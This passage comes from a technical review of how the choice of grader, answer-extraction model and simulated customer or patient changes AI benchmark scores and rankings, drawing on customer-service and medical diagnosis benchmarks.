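Ordinary significance tests give no such guarantee when repeated after every item. On the same anchors, a standard test used this way raised false alarms in 75% of simulated runs with no change.

Li tested the method by drawing simulated streams of 1,200 items from two public datasets. When the grader changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, and raised no alarm in the other ten. It never identified the product as the cause, partly because the program in step 4 checks only for falling scores.

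A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it lowered the product's scores too. With an allowance of 300 outputs in step 5, the method correctly attributed the drop to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. It became unreliable with too few anchors. In a test with an artificially harsh grader, 50 anchors, one check per 20 outputs and a shorter allowance, it wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

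If both the grader and the product have changed, the method deliberately reports only the grader's change. A team must then address that change before it can trust any verdict on the product. The anchors also lose their value if people's standards change, so a team must have them regraded from time to time.

If a hosted doctor model scores lower in autumn than in spring, a benchmark builder who saved the spring transcripts can have the current grader mark them again. If the spring scores don't change, the drop probably comes from the autumn conversations. The doctor model, the simulated patient or random variation between runs could have caused it, and re-grading can't show which.

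### Putting the grader's version on the score

Pei, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, handle new grader versions by naming the grader in each score. ROSE measures how well AI systems turn questions into database queries. A ROSE score tagged "o3-2504" uses OpenAI's April 2025 release of o3 as the grader. When the team adopts a new grader, old scores remain valid under their old tag and new scores get a new tag, so readers can see which scores they can compare.

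Pei and colleagues will replace the grader only if a candidate beats it on all four of their measures of agreement with experts, calculated on 585 expert-labelled queries. This rule prevents them from adopting a grader just because it is new, but it could also delay a useful upgrade, since a candidate that was much better on three measures and slightly worse on the fourth would fail.

A tag that gives only the model and month omits the settings and the prompt, and the prompt's wording made a large difference to Mistral Small 3.2. *SEPAL* (2026), a study of cooperating language models, also tags its answer extraction, storing the extraction program's version in every results file.

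On the harder of two sets of queries, the hosted model o3 agreed with the same expert labels at a kappa of 0.81. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also hosted, reached 0.65. The open-weight Qwen3-235B scored about the same as Gemini, and the much smaller Qwen3-30B reached 0.63. The open-weight graders were therefore less accurate than the best hosted grader, but about as accurate as Gemini.

### How accurate are extraction models?

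Benchmark builders have to decide what counts as an answer before they can measure whether a model extracts it correctly. *3MDBench* (2025), a benchmark of medical consultations, instructs its extraction model to return only a diagnosis that the doctor presents as final. If the doctor gives several with equal confidence, the model should return them all, and if it is unclear whether the doctor has settled on any, it should return "none". A doctor model that hedges could therefore receive no credit.

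Most published checks report low error rates:

- *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, found that its extraction model was faithful in 98% to 99% of 100 sampled answers. In the one clear error, the evaluated model had changed its answer partway through and the extraction model missed the correction. A person reviewed only the five answers that GPT-4o had flagged and ten others, so some errors may have gone unnoticed.
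- For *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), three doctors compared extracted items with the original hospital notes. Accuracy ranged from 92.2% to 99.8%, depending on the section of the note. Notes are an easier source than conversations in some ways, because nobody changes their mind halfway through.
- In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), a grading model agreed with a consensus of doctors on whether the diagnosis was right in all 100 sampled cases. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be about 3%.
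- *Improving Interactive Diagnostic Ability of a Large Language Model Agent* (2025) used the open-weight DeepSeek V3 to decide whether two descriptions named the same disease. It recognised 98.3% and 97.6% of matches between doctors' wording and the official disease codes in two sets of 10,000 hospital records.

The DeepSeek test measures how often right answers earn credit, but not how often wrong ones do. Each pair came from the same patient's record and was supposed to match, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Correcting a benchmark's reported accuracy requires both rates.

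Overall averages like these also can't show whether the errors affect all the evaluated models equally. The clearest evidence that they may not comes from mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular programs that use fixed rules to compare an answer with the reference. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were right. But they rejected about 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on a particularly hard set of questions, often because the answer was in an unexpected form.

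The rejection rate rose as the evaluated models got stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that only the stronger models could solve the complex problems whose answers the rules handled badly. This means fixed rules, which cost almost nothing to run, can understate a better model's lead. GPT-4o labeled the answers right or wrong in this study, but its labels agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,000 (kappa 0.93).

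*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) uses a sound design for finding such differences. A person labelled 1,200 answers, 100 from each of three evaluated models on each of four tests, so the team could check rules and a grading model separately for each evaluated model.

### Small open models against rules and hosted models

A small model may be enough for a builder who wants something more flexible than rules. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to find the final answer in a long response and compare it with the reference. They tested each version on human-labelled responses, including some from other language models and benchmarks that weren't used in training. Every version was more than 95% accurate overall. The smallest beat every other method except GPT-4o, and a version with 3 billion parameters beat GPT-4o too.

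Huang and colleagues gave two of these models a harder test, using only mathematics answers that a rule-based program had not accepted. The table compares the two models with other small open models.

| Model checking the answer | Size, in billions of parameters | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 84% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 | 79% | 59% |
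| xVerify | 0.5 | 79% | 62% |
| xVerify | 3 | 90% | 78% |
| general-verifier | 1.5 | 90% | 86% |

Training for the task mattered more than size. General-verifier, which was trained to check answers, found far more of the right answers than general-purpose models almost five times as large. The gap between these results and the 95% above also shows how much measured accuracy depends on the cases sampled. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer small models may do better.

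Huang and colleagues also combined the two methods by checking answers with rules first and sending only the rejected ones to a model. The combination recognized about three percentage points more of the right answers than rules alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were still right. A medical benchmark could do the same by accepting exact matches to the reference diagnosis or its listed synonyms and sending the rest to a pinned model.

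If the evaluated models state their answers clearly, rules may be enough to extract them. In *ABCD* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, most models followed the requested format in about 98% of their answers. *REST* (2025), which gives models several problems at once, kept rule-based extraction even though an extraction model raised scores modestly, because using that model would have cost more and might have made the results less stable.

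But *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) reports that different handwritten rules extracted different answers, or none, from the same response. It instead asks the evaluated model to restate its final answer in a separate step, which gave better results than the rules, including in human checks. For the coughing man, the benchmark could ask the doctor model for a single diagnosis after the consultation. That would leave less for the extraction model to interpret, but it would also hide whether the doctor had told the patient clearly.

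Changing the extraction model can change the gaps between models' scores without changing their ranking. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) used six extraction models on the same reasoning texts from Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen3. DeepSeek scored lowest on the study's main measure with all six, and no extraction model consistently favoured its own family. But DeepSeek scored 0.14 and the other two 0.15 with GPT-5.2, compared with 0.13 and 0.21 with GPT-5.4. Scores varied by about 0.05 between runs, so some of that difference may be noise.

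### When to replace an ageing component

Using the old grader keeps new results on the same scale as old ones, which may be all a developer needs to check for regressions.

The argument for replacing an old grading model gets stronger as the evaluated models improve. Huang and colleagues' fixed rules made more mistakes on stronger models' answers, and an old grader may well do the same when doctors' reasoning becomes too complex for it to grade accurately. A new grader can also be clearly better, and keeping Gemma 3 for continuity would have preserved a worse ranking. Gemma 4, which changed the ranking so much, had a correlation of 0.59 with the human reviewers' views of soundness, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five graders.

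Regrading the whole archive avoids most of this conflict. A builder who has saved every transcript can run a new grader on all of them, including those from evaluated models that their providers have since withdrawn. All the results are then on one scale, with no need for a conversion table that might fail as it did for Gemma. Regrading often costs little. Sunkavalli paid about $460 for more than 110,000 grading calls, although long consultations would cost more to grade than essays.

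Regrading can still cause confusion, because published scores and rankings may change after other people have cited them. The builder can limit this by publishing the old and new scores side by side with version tags, and by keeping the old grader's files so that anyone can check the earlier numbers. It makes sense to switch when the old grader makes clearly more errors than a candidate on a recent sample of human-graded transcripts, or when its errors affect some evaluated models more than others. The sample has to be recent because transcripts from older models can't show how well a grader handles newer models' answers.

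An outdated patient model is harder to replace than an answer extractor, because the benchmark's builder has to rerun every consultation and can't do so for evaluated models that are no longer available.

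## Changing only the simulated customer

Researchers test the simulator with a *simulator swap*, in which they rerun the whole benchmark with a new simulator and keep the evaluated models, tasks and scoring the same. The rerun is necessary because re-scoring saved transcripts can't test the simulator. Several teams have done simulator swaps with τ-bench, a family of customer-service benchmarks.

### How τ-bench works

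*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to play the customer of an online shop or an airline. The simulator receives private instructions for each task. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money. The evaluated model, called the agent, has the shop's policy and tools for looking up and changing orders, but must learn what Davis wants by talking to her.

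When the simulator ends the conversation, a program compares the shop's final database with the correct one, the step that Chen found faulty in one set-up. The program also searches the agent's messages for any figures the customer asked for. The conversation gets a mark of 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise, and the average of these marks is the *reward*. Yao and colleagues concede that a mark of 1 doesn't guarantee good service, because an agent might process a return without asking the customer to confirm it. The program also doesn't check whether the customer followed the instructions.

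*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools. For example, the agent can't turn off airplane mode on the customer's phone, so it has to ask the simulated customer, which operates a mock phone. Human reviewers found that GPT-4.1, playing the customer, made errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. Errors bad enough to make the task impossible occurred in 13%, 12% and 6%, respectively. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom figures to the mock phone, since it leaves the simulator less to make up.

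Other manual checks found different error rates. *AURA* (2025) reports that a GPT-4o customer strayed from its instructions in 11 of 50 airline conversations, sometimes by being too proactive. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which covers banking, reports errors that could prevent success in 4 of 194.

### Seven customers for one agent

Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, measured how well simulators follow their instructions and how much the choice of simulator changes the reward. They ran one agent, GPT-5.5, on 375 retail, airline, telecom and banking tasks with seven simulators, including three open-weight models that they ran locally.

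Their *fidelity score* is the share of conversations in which the simulator meets every criterion that applies to it. The criteria test whether the simulator follows its instructions, so the score doesn't show how closely it resembles real customers. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for each task and had to quote the instruction behind each one. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the criteria, and Opus then graded the conversations without knowing which simulator had produced them. The score is strict because a single breach fails the whole conversation. With an average of 5.7 criteria per task, a simulator that met each one 97% of the time would score only about 0.84 if its breaches were independent.

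| Model playing the customer | Where it ran | Fidelity | GPT-5.5's reward | Cost per conversation, in US cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Hosted | 0.864 | 0.796 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Locally | 0.845 | 0.737 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hosted | 0.778 | 0.784 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Locally | 0.759 | 0.720 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Hosted | 0.752 | 0.720 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Locally | 0.612 | 0.779 | 2.5 |
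| GPT-5.4-mini | Hosted | 0.599 | 0.644 | 1.4 |

GPT-5.5's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 when only the simulated customer changed. The range was widest in retail, from 0.588 with GPT-5.4-mini as the customer to 0.886 with Gemini, and narrowest in banking, where GPT-5.5 did poorly with every customer. Each task ran only once per simulator, so some of the spread is random variation between runs, but that can't plausibly explain a 30-point gap over 114 retail tasks.

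An agent can earn a high reward even when the simulated customer breaks its instructions. GPT-5.5 did almost as well with Qwen as the customer as it did with Claude Sonnet, though Qwen broke its instructions in well over a third of its conversations. Across all seven simulators, the customer broke at least one instruction in 24.4% of the conversations that the agent completed successfully.

Fidelity was lowest in telecom for all seven simulators, the opposite of what Barres and colleagues found. Perhaps the newer criteria are stricter about volunteered information. Error rates aren't comparable between studies that count errors differently.

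### Why premature disclosure barely changes the reward

Under the benchmark's instructions, the simulator should reveal information gradually and wait until the agent asks. The most common breach was revealing information too early, with 480 failures, compared with 134 for departing from the customer's goal. In one telecom task, Qwen opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002."

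The agent would normally have asked for those details, found the same account and repaired the same fault. Since the program checks only the final state, the conversation scores 1 either way. A customer who gives up halfway or accepts the wrong outcome usually leaves that state wrong. Jain and Sandhu compared conversations with and without each fault, within each combination of simulator and domain. The agent's success rate was 51.5 percentage points lower on average when the customer departed from the goal, but only 4.3 points lower when the customer disclosed something early. The median difference for early disclosure was a success rate 3.3 points higher.

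These comparisons are between different tasks, so they are not a controlled experiment. If simulators tend to volunteer more information on complicated tasks, the difficulty of those tasks could hide some of the help the agent received.

Premature disclosure did reduce the agent's work. In successful conversations with this fault, GPT-5.5 made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average, so it earned the same mark while gathering less information.

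The effect on scores is probably larger in a medical benchmark. A shop's agent has to identify the customer before it can change an order, but a doctor model can reach a diagnosis without asking the coughing man about his medicines, so a patient who mentions them unprompted can change the result. GPT-5.5 is also a strong agent that presumably seldom fails to ask for the information it needs, so a weaker agent might gain more from a talkative customer.

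### Gemma against the hosted simulators

Gemma 4 31B followed its instructions more faithfully than three of the four hosted simulators, and it cost less than a tenth as much per conversation as Claude Sonnet. The fourth, Gemini, scored 1.9 points higher but cost 3.2 times as much as Gemma. That gap is smaller than its standard error, about 2.6 points if the conversations are independent. Gemma was more faithful than Gemini in telecom (0.781 versus 0.711) and less faithful in the other three domains. For this benchmark, a builder could use a downloadable model as the simulated customer without any clear loss of fidelity.

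Jain and Sandhu estimated the costs for the three local models by counting the tokens and applying the public prices of a company that hosts the same models. A team with idle hardware might pay less, and a team that has to buy hardware would pay more.

They suggest that builders decide how much fidelity they need and then choose the cheapest simulator that reaches it. That would be GPT-4.1-mini for a minimum of 0.75, Gemma 31B for 0.84, and Gemini for 0.86. This is a sensible way to choose, although the data don't reliably distinguish 0.84 from 0.86.

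A bigger difficulty is that the overall score combines very different faults. Without the criteria on disclosure, Qwen rises from sixth place to third and the smaller Gemma falls from fourth to last. The smaller Gemma's faults included saying that it was turning off airplane mode without touching the mock phone. Across the seven simulators, skill at withholding information was almost unrelated to performance on everything else (a correlation of 0.07). The overall score could therefore lead the builder of a diagnostic benchmark to choose the wrong model, so it would be better to check the disclosure results separately.

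The fidelity score also misses some faults. In telecom, a program can check whether the customer carried out the required actions on the phone. It found that the customer had not done so in 54 of 658 conversations, and in 23 of those the simulator had passed every criterion. Counting these failures would lower the simulators' telecom scores by 1 to 7 points without changing their order. Opus both wrote and applied the criteria, and only one of the two authors checked a sample by hand.

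The simulators also ran with different settings. Qwen reasoned before each reply, and the Gemma models did not. Sonnet ran without extended reasoning because the software failed to pass on that setting. The table therefore ranks seven particular configurations, and a different setting might change a model's place.

### Scores change more than rankings

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) mainly compares simulators with human participants, but it also tests the same agent with different simulators. The agent, GPT-4o, attempted τ-bench's 115 retail tasks three times with each of four simulated customers. It succeeded in 67.0% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

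The gap of nearly 9 points between the two Claude versions is about three standard errors, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. Seshadri and colleagues can't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 is more capable or had seen the tasks in training. If a leaderboard had switched its simulated customer to the newer version halfway through the year, GPT-4o could have gained nearly 9 points without improving. The team had also considered Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of the models in the original benchmark, but Anthropic had retired it in October 2025.

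Neither this swap nor UserProxyBench can show whether the choice of simulated customer changes how agents rank, because each included only one agent. Results from one agent can't establish whether changing the simulator would shift every agent's score by the same amount or affect some agents more than others. Jain and Sandhu list testing a second agent among the next steps for their own study.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison in an appendix. The Amazon team wanted to compare the open model it had trained fairly with others, so it ran four agents in three domains with three versions of Claude Sonnet as the simulated customer. Each agent attempted every task four times. The table shows the success rates in retail.

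| Agent | Customer: Sonnet 4 | Customer: Sonnet 4.5 | Customer: Sonnet 5 | Change from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air (early version) | 69.1 | 84.6 | 86.6 | +17.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 68.2 | 82.2 | 86.4 | +18.2 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 68.4 | 73.7 | 75.7 | +7.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 57.0 | 74.8 | 80.7 | +23.7 |
| Average | 65.7 | 78.8 | 82.4 | +16.7 |

With Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4 as the simulated customer, the four agents gained 16.7 points on average, but GLM-4.5-Air gained 24 and INTELLECT-3 only 7. A team that tested just one of these two agents would therefore have reported a very different effect from a team that tested just the other. The change also reversed their order. INTELLECT-3 led GLM-4.5-Air by 11.4 points with Sonnet 4 and trailed it by 5 with Sonnet 5. Each retail score comes from about 450 conversations, so run noise is unlikely to explain a reversal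 that large.

Chang and colleagues nevertheless describe the rankings as more stable than the scores, and the full results support this. In telecom, the four agents ranked in the same order with every customer. In retail, Rufus-Air came first with all three customers, though it led by only 0.2 points when Sonnet 5 played the customer. In airline, Nemotron led with two of the customers and Rufus-Air with the third.

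When each agent's results are averaged over the three domains, replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5 as the simulated customer raises the average score by 10.7 points, and each agent's own gain is within about 2.1 points of that. Only GLM and INTELLECT change places in the averaged ranking, and they are never more than 3 points apart. A benchmark with several kinds of task may therefore rank agents more reliably than one with a single kind, because a customer that suits an agent in one domain may not suit it in another.

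The shift in absolute scores still matters when comparing published results. Chang and colleagues used Sonnet 5 as the customer, and they point out that Artificial Analysis uses an open-weight Qwen3 model and that NVIDIA's report doesn't name its simulator. A 10-point difference between scores from two of these sources could come entirely from the choice of simulated customer.

All three customers in the Rufus-Air swap were Claude Sonnet models, which may share habits. Rankings may be less stable when the customers come from different developers. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested this with three agents, using Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in turn as both the simulated user and the grader. Agents were scored on the share of tasks they solved in all three attempts. Claude was the best agent every time, but Gemini beat GPT-5.4 by 5.3 points when Claude was the simulated user and grader,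 and lost by 13.2 points when GPT-5.4 was.

That is a large reversal on a small test. The scores are all consistent with a set of 38 tasks, so each task would be worth 2.6 points and Claude's lead in two of the three set-ups would be one task. The simulator and the grading model changed together, so nobody can tell which of them favoured GPT-5.4.

Models don't consistently score higher when paired with a model from their own family. In *Claw-Eval*, GPT-5.4 lost 13 points when its own family replaced Claude in the supporting roles, while the other two agents lost 25 on average. But Gemini lost slightly more than the others when its own family took over. In *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle other people's emotions, the two simulators, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each gave their own model a higher score. Without those self-scored models, the two rankings agreed closely,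 with a rank correlation of 0.93, so the doubtful scores are mainly those of agents tested with a copy of themselves.

### An open-weight customer in Japanese

That problem arises in *J-tau*, a Japanese version of τ-bench with an open-weight model as its standard simulated customer. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated the tasks and replaced American names, airports and prices with Japanese ones. They then looked for a customer among open-weight models that run on eight H100 chips.

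They tried three candidates, each with the same three agents, and had GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors in what the customer said and did. It counted an error as critical if the error affected the test result. The ranges in the table cover the three agents.

| Model playing the customer | Conversations with any error | Conversations with a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2-FP8 | 54–63% | 18–24% |
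| Qwen3.5-397B | 66–78% | 34–50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70–84% | 42–52% |

GLM-5.2-FP8, a version with 8-bit weights, was clearly the best of the three with every agent, and Yano and colleagues adopted it. It still made many errors, but when GPT-5.6 Sol later examined why conversations had failed, it attributed only 43 failures to the customer in 834 conversations between GLM and a GLM agent, or about 5%. Many of the errors GPT-5.6 Sol had labelled critical may therefore have done no harm or even helped the agent.

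GLM-5.2-FP8 is also one of the 18 models that J-tau ranks. It scores highest among the open-weight models and comes second to Claude Fable 5 in both airline and telecom. Yano and colleagues found that GLM did not make fewer mistakes as a customer when the agent was also GLM. This is reassuring, but a GLM agent might still have an advantage if it finds a GLM customer's phrasing easier to interpret or makes the same assumptions about an ambiguous request.

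GLM also had a third role, which was to help find impossible tasks. Yano and colleagues ran the airline and retail tasks three times with GLM and inspected those it failed at least twice. They acknowledge that an impossible task could have stayed in the benchmark if GLM happened to pass it. The simplest test for favouritism would be to run GLM and a few close rivals again with Qwen3.5-397B as the customer. If GLM kept its place in the ranking, its double role as customer and tested model would matter much less.

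Yano and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the language of the customer's instructions. In J-tau, the general rules for playing a customer are in Japanese. The team put them into English, added an instruction to speak Japanese, and reran the 114 retail tasks three times with five agents. The same model played the customer throughout.

| Agent | Failures blamed on the customer, Japanese rules | Failures blamed on the customer, English rules | Successes out of 342, Japanese rules | Successes out of 342, English rules |
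|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 16 | 8 | 291 | 299 |
| GLM-5.2-FP8 | 36 | 12 | 279 | 305 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15 | 8 | 259 | 258 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37 | 19 | 249 | 271 |
| llm-jp-4.1-33b | 21 | 10 | 234 | 260 |

Failures caused by the simulated customer fell by about half or more for every agent. Most of these failures had happened because the customer ended the conversation too early, and only the general rules explain when to end it. GLM evidently followed those rules better in English.

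With the change, GLM and llm-jp each gained 26 successes and gpt-oss gained none, so GLM overtook Qwen and gpt-oss fell from third place to last. With 342 conversations per agent, chance could explain these changes in rank. But the customer's behaviour improved too consistently to dismiss, and the improvement came from the prompt alone. A team that pinned GLM's weights but translated its instructions would have a noticeably different customer.

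Yano and colleagues kept the Japanese rules because they wanted the whole benchmark in Japanese, and they expect newer models to follow those rules better. They plan to reconsider which model simulates the customer as models improve. Changing it would mean rerunning all 18 agents to keep the ranking comparable.

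## Changing only the simulated patient

In customer-service tests, changing the simulated customer raised one agent's success rate by 24 points and another's by only 7. Medical scores should depend on the simulator at least as much, because a simulated patient can give away the diagnosis. Yet three medical benchmark papers compared different simulated patients and concluded that the change made little difference. Their detailed results support this conclusion in some cases but not in others.

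### Swaps that barely changed the score

*MedRoundsQA* turns 1,387 exam questions and journal cases into consultations. To choose the simulated patient, it tested how well GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek-Chat kept to the written case record, using 100 conversations per candidate. DeepSeek-Chat did best or nearly best with each of three doctor models, so it became the benchmark's fixed patient.

The builders then had GPT-4o play the doctor on 100 cases with each of the three patient models. The doctor diagnosed 30% of the cases correctly with DeepSeek-Chat as the patient, 31% with GPT-4o and 29% with Claude. They concluded that the choice of patient model matters little.

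A sample of 100 cases is too small to establish this. Suppose replacing one simulated patient with another changed the outcome of 20 cases, in either direction. The standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points, so a true effect of 8 or 9 points could be measured as 1 point.

GPT-4o may also depend unusually little on the patient in this benchmark. The doctor model starts with a short chart of examination findings. In one published record, of a man with emphysema, the chart already contains the X-ray signs of over-inflated lungs. Across the benchmark, GPT-4o's questions brought out only 10% of the information in the records. A doctor model that gets so little information from the patient will probably score about the same whichever model plays the patient.

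Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested more than one doctor in *MIND*. MIND is a system that interviews psychiatric patients and classifies each as having depression, anxiety, a mixture of the two, or something else. The team built its simulated patients from Chinese hospital records and kept 400 records for testing. They compared MIND with DDO, an earlier consultation system, and with a Qwen3-8B model trained on the same example conversations as MIND. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses, with averages added.

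| Model playing the patient | Trained Qwen3-8B as doctor | DDO as doctor | MIND as doctor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.4 | 60.0 | 69.0 | 60.8 |
| GLM 4.7 | 52.1 | 58.9 | 67.4 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 50.8 | 57.2 | 66.1 | 58.0 |
| Average | 52.1 | 58.7 | 67.5 | 59.4 |

Replacing the Qwen patient with the Llama one lowered the three scores by 2.6, 2.8 and 2.9 points, so almost the entire change was a main effect. MIND's average is 8.07 points above the overall mean of 59.43, and the Qwen patient's is 1.37 above it, so without an interaction effect MIND would score 68.87 with the Qwen patient. It actually scored 69.0, so the interaction effect is +0.13. The same calculation gives all nine:

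| Model playing the patient | Trained Qwen3-8B as doctor | DDO as doctor | MIND as doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.07 | −0.07 | +0.13 |
| GLM 4.7 | −0.03 | +0.17 | −0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

The largest is 0.17 points, while the best and worst doctors are 15 points apart. If these figures are typical, a builder could fix any of the three patients and get the same ranking of doctors.

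The interaction effects are surprisingly small, though. MIND generates text with some randomness (a temperature of 1.0), so its results should vary between runs. If even one case in ten changed between right and wrong from run to run, chance alone would produce interaction effects of about 0.7 points on 400 cases. The table may average several runs, because each of the 400 cases is worth 0.25 points and a single run can't produce a score such as 67.4%. But reducing the noise to the size of the reported effects would take dozens of runs. The table is reasonable evidence that the interaction effects were small, but not that they were as small as a tenth of a point.

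The three doctors are also all built on Qwen3-8B. If a Qwen patient's answers are easier for such doctors to interpret, the advantage would help all three and raise that patient's average rather than appear as an interaction effect. The Qwen patient does have the highest average. Li and colleagues ran the swap to check that MIND didn't owe its lead to sharing a model family with its patient. The results resolve this concern for MIND's lead over DDO, which shares the family too, but not for its 19.5-point lead over GPT-4o in the main test, because GPT-4o was not in the swap.

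### A swap whose effect depended on the doctor

In many Chinese hospitals, patients go straight to a specialist department and need help choosing one. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models help them choose. The evaluated model greets the patient, asks questions, and names a department after the opening exchange and again after each of five further turns. The test uses 860 patient records and the department lists of two hospitals, with 45 and 25 departments.

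GPT-4o played the patient in the main test, and the team repeated the test for some of the doctors with DeepSeek-Chat as the patient. The two hospitals' columns seem to be swapped in the DeepSeek results, because nearly every doctor does better with 45 departments than with 25, the opposite of the main results. The table below switches them back. If the published columns are right, most of the changes are larger than those shown here. The figures are percentages of correct referrals after the last turn, and the changes are calculated from the unrounded scores.

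| Model playing the doctor | 45 departments, GPT-4o patient | 45 departments, DeepSeek patient | Change | Change with 25 departments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 69.5 | +1.6 | −0.8 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 58.1 | 63.9 | +5.8 | +3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 56.1 | 64.4 | +8.3 | +7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 47.6 | 45.6 | −2.1 | +1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 53.5 | +6.7 | +2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.4 | 50.3 | +3.9 | +4.5 |
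| Gemma 9B | 41.0 | 59.3 | +18.3 | +14.2 |
| Mixtral | 21.5 | 22.3 | +0.8 | +1.6 |

Liu and colleagues describe the rankings as broadly consistent, and GPT-4o comes first and Mixtral last with both simulated patients. On the longer list, however, Gemma rises from seventh to fourth and Llama falls from fourth to seventh. The doctors gained 5.4 points on average on that list, but Gemma gained 18 and Llama lost 2. Such interaction effects are almost absent from MIND's table.

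With 860 cases, chance can't explain Gemma's gain. But some of it may have little to do with medical judgement. The doctor has to give the department's name exactly as it appears on the list, and a small model may do this less reliably as the conversation gets longer. With the GPT-4o patient, Gemma's accuracy fell from 52% after the second follow-up question to 41% after the fifth. With the DeepSeek patient, it stayed close to 59% throughout. The GPT-4o patient's replies would produce this pattern whether they confused the doctor or only disrupted its formatting.

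Another possible cause is that DeepSeek-Chat put more useful information into its first answer. After the opening exchange, in which the doctor only asks how it can help, GPT-4o as the doctor was already right in 68.8% of cases on the longer list with the DeepSeek patient, compared with 62.4% with the GPT-4o patient. After five more turns the gap had shrunk from 6.4 points to 1.6, as one would expect if a good doctor can ask for what a quieter patient leaves out. Gemma's gap grew over the same turns, from 8.8 points to 18.3.

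*PULSE-CARE* (Dutta, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) audits clinical benchmarks that use simulated patients. According to Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, the audit showed that scores change substantially when the patient simulator changes, so a score holds only for the simulator that produced it. Their summary gives no figures and does not mention rankings, so it is consistent with either a large, equal shift in every doctor's score or a complete reordering of the doctors.

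### The same model as a different patient

A simulated patient consists of a model and its instructions, and new instructions can change scores more than a new model does.

*MedRoundsQA* kept DeepSeek-Chat as the patient and paired the same case record with several personas, which differ in education, command of English, occupation and mood. Differences in results between personas therefore can't be due to some cases being harder than others.

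The patient's education had the strongest effect. Diagnostic accuracy rose by about 7 or 8 points from the least to the most educated patient, and it rose for every doctor model tested. Broken English also lowered accuracy, while mood had a modest effect that varied between doctor models. The earlier swap of the patient's model had changed accuracy by at most 2 points.

The builders treat the education gap as a question of fairness, since a medical chatbot that helps educated people more would be a serious problem. But the personas differ in how much they say as well as in vocabulary. A patient with elementary schooling typically answers in one to three sentences, while one with medical training answers in five to eight and may suggest possible diagnoses. The general instructions tell every patient not to draw medical conclusions, so the simulator's instructions conflict. Every patient has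 the same record, but the educated one probably passes on more of it and may add a good guess at the diagnosis.

If the man with the cough were a nurse, he would be more likely to say that he suspects his lisinopril, and any doctor model would then do well. To measure fairness separately from premature disclosure, a builder could count how many facts from the record each persona reveals per question, or require every persona to reveal the same facts in different words.

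When the builders chose their patient model, they required it to answer "No" about any symptom missing from the record. The published patient prompt instead requires "I am not sure about that", which would leave reflux open as a possible cause of the man's cough. Two teams could therefore fix the same DeepSeek model as the patient and still get different consultations if they followed different rules.

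Li and colleagues tested 15 systems with two versions of their simulated patient, PsySim-Std and PsySim-Adapt. They list one fixed Qwen3 model for the patient, so the versions seem to differ in their instructions, not in the model. Every system scored 7 to 12 points lower with PsySim-Adapt, whereas replacing the Qwen model with Llama had lowered scores by at most 2.9 points. In an automatic check, the PsySim-Adapt patient gave answers the doctor could use somewhat less often (89% versus 93%) and more often mentioned a symptom that wasn't in its profile (5.4% versus 3.1%).

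The ranking stayed mostly the same after this larger change. MIND's 8-billion-parameter version was still first, followed by the same two models. HuatuoGPT-o1, previously fourth, swapped places with a smaller version of MIND, previously sixth. The two had been only 3.5 points apart, so the swap could be due to chance.

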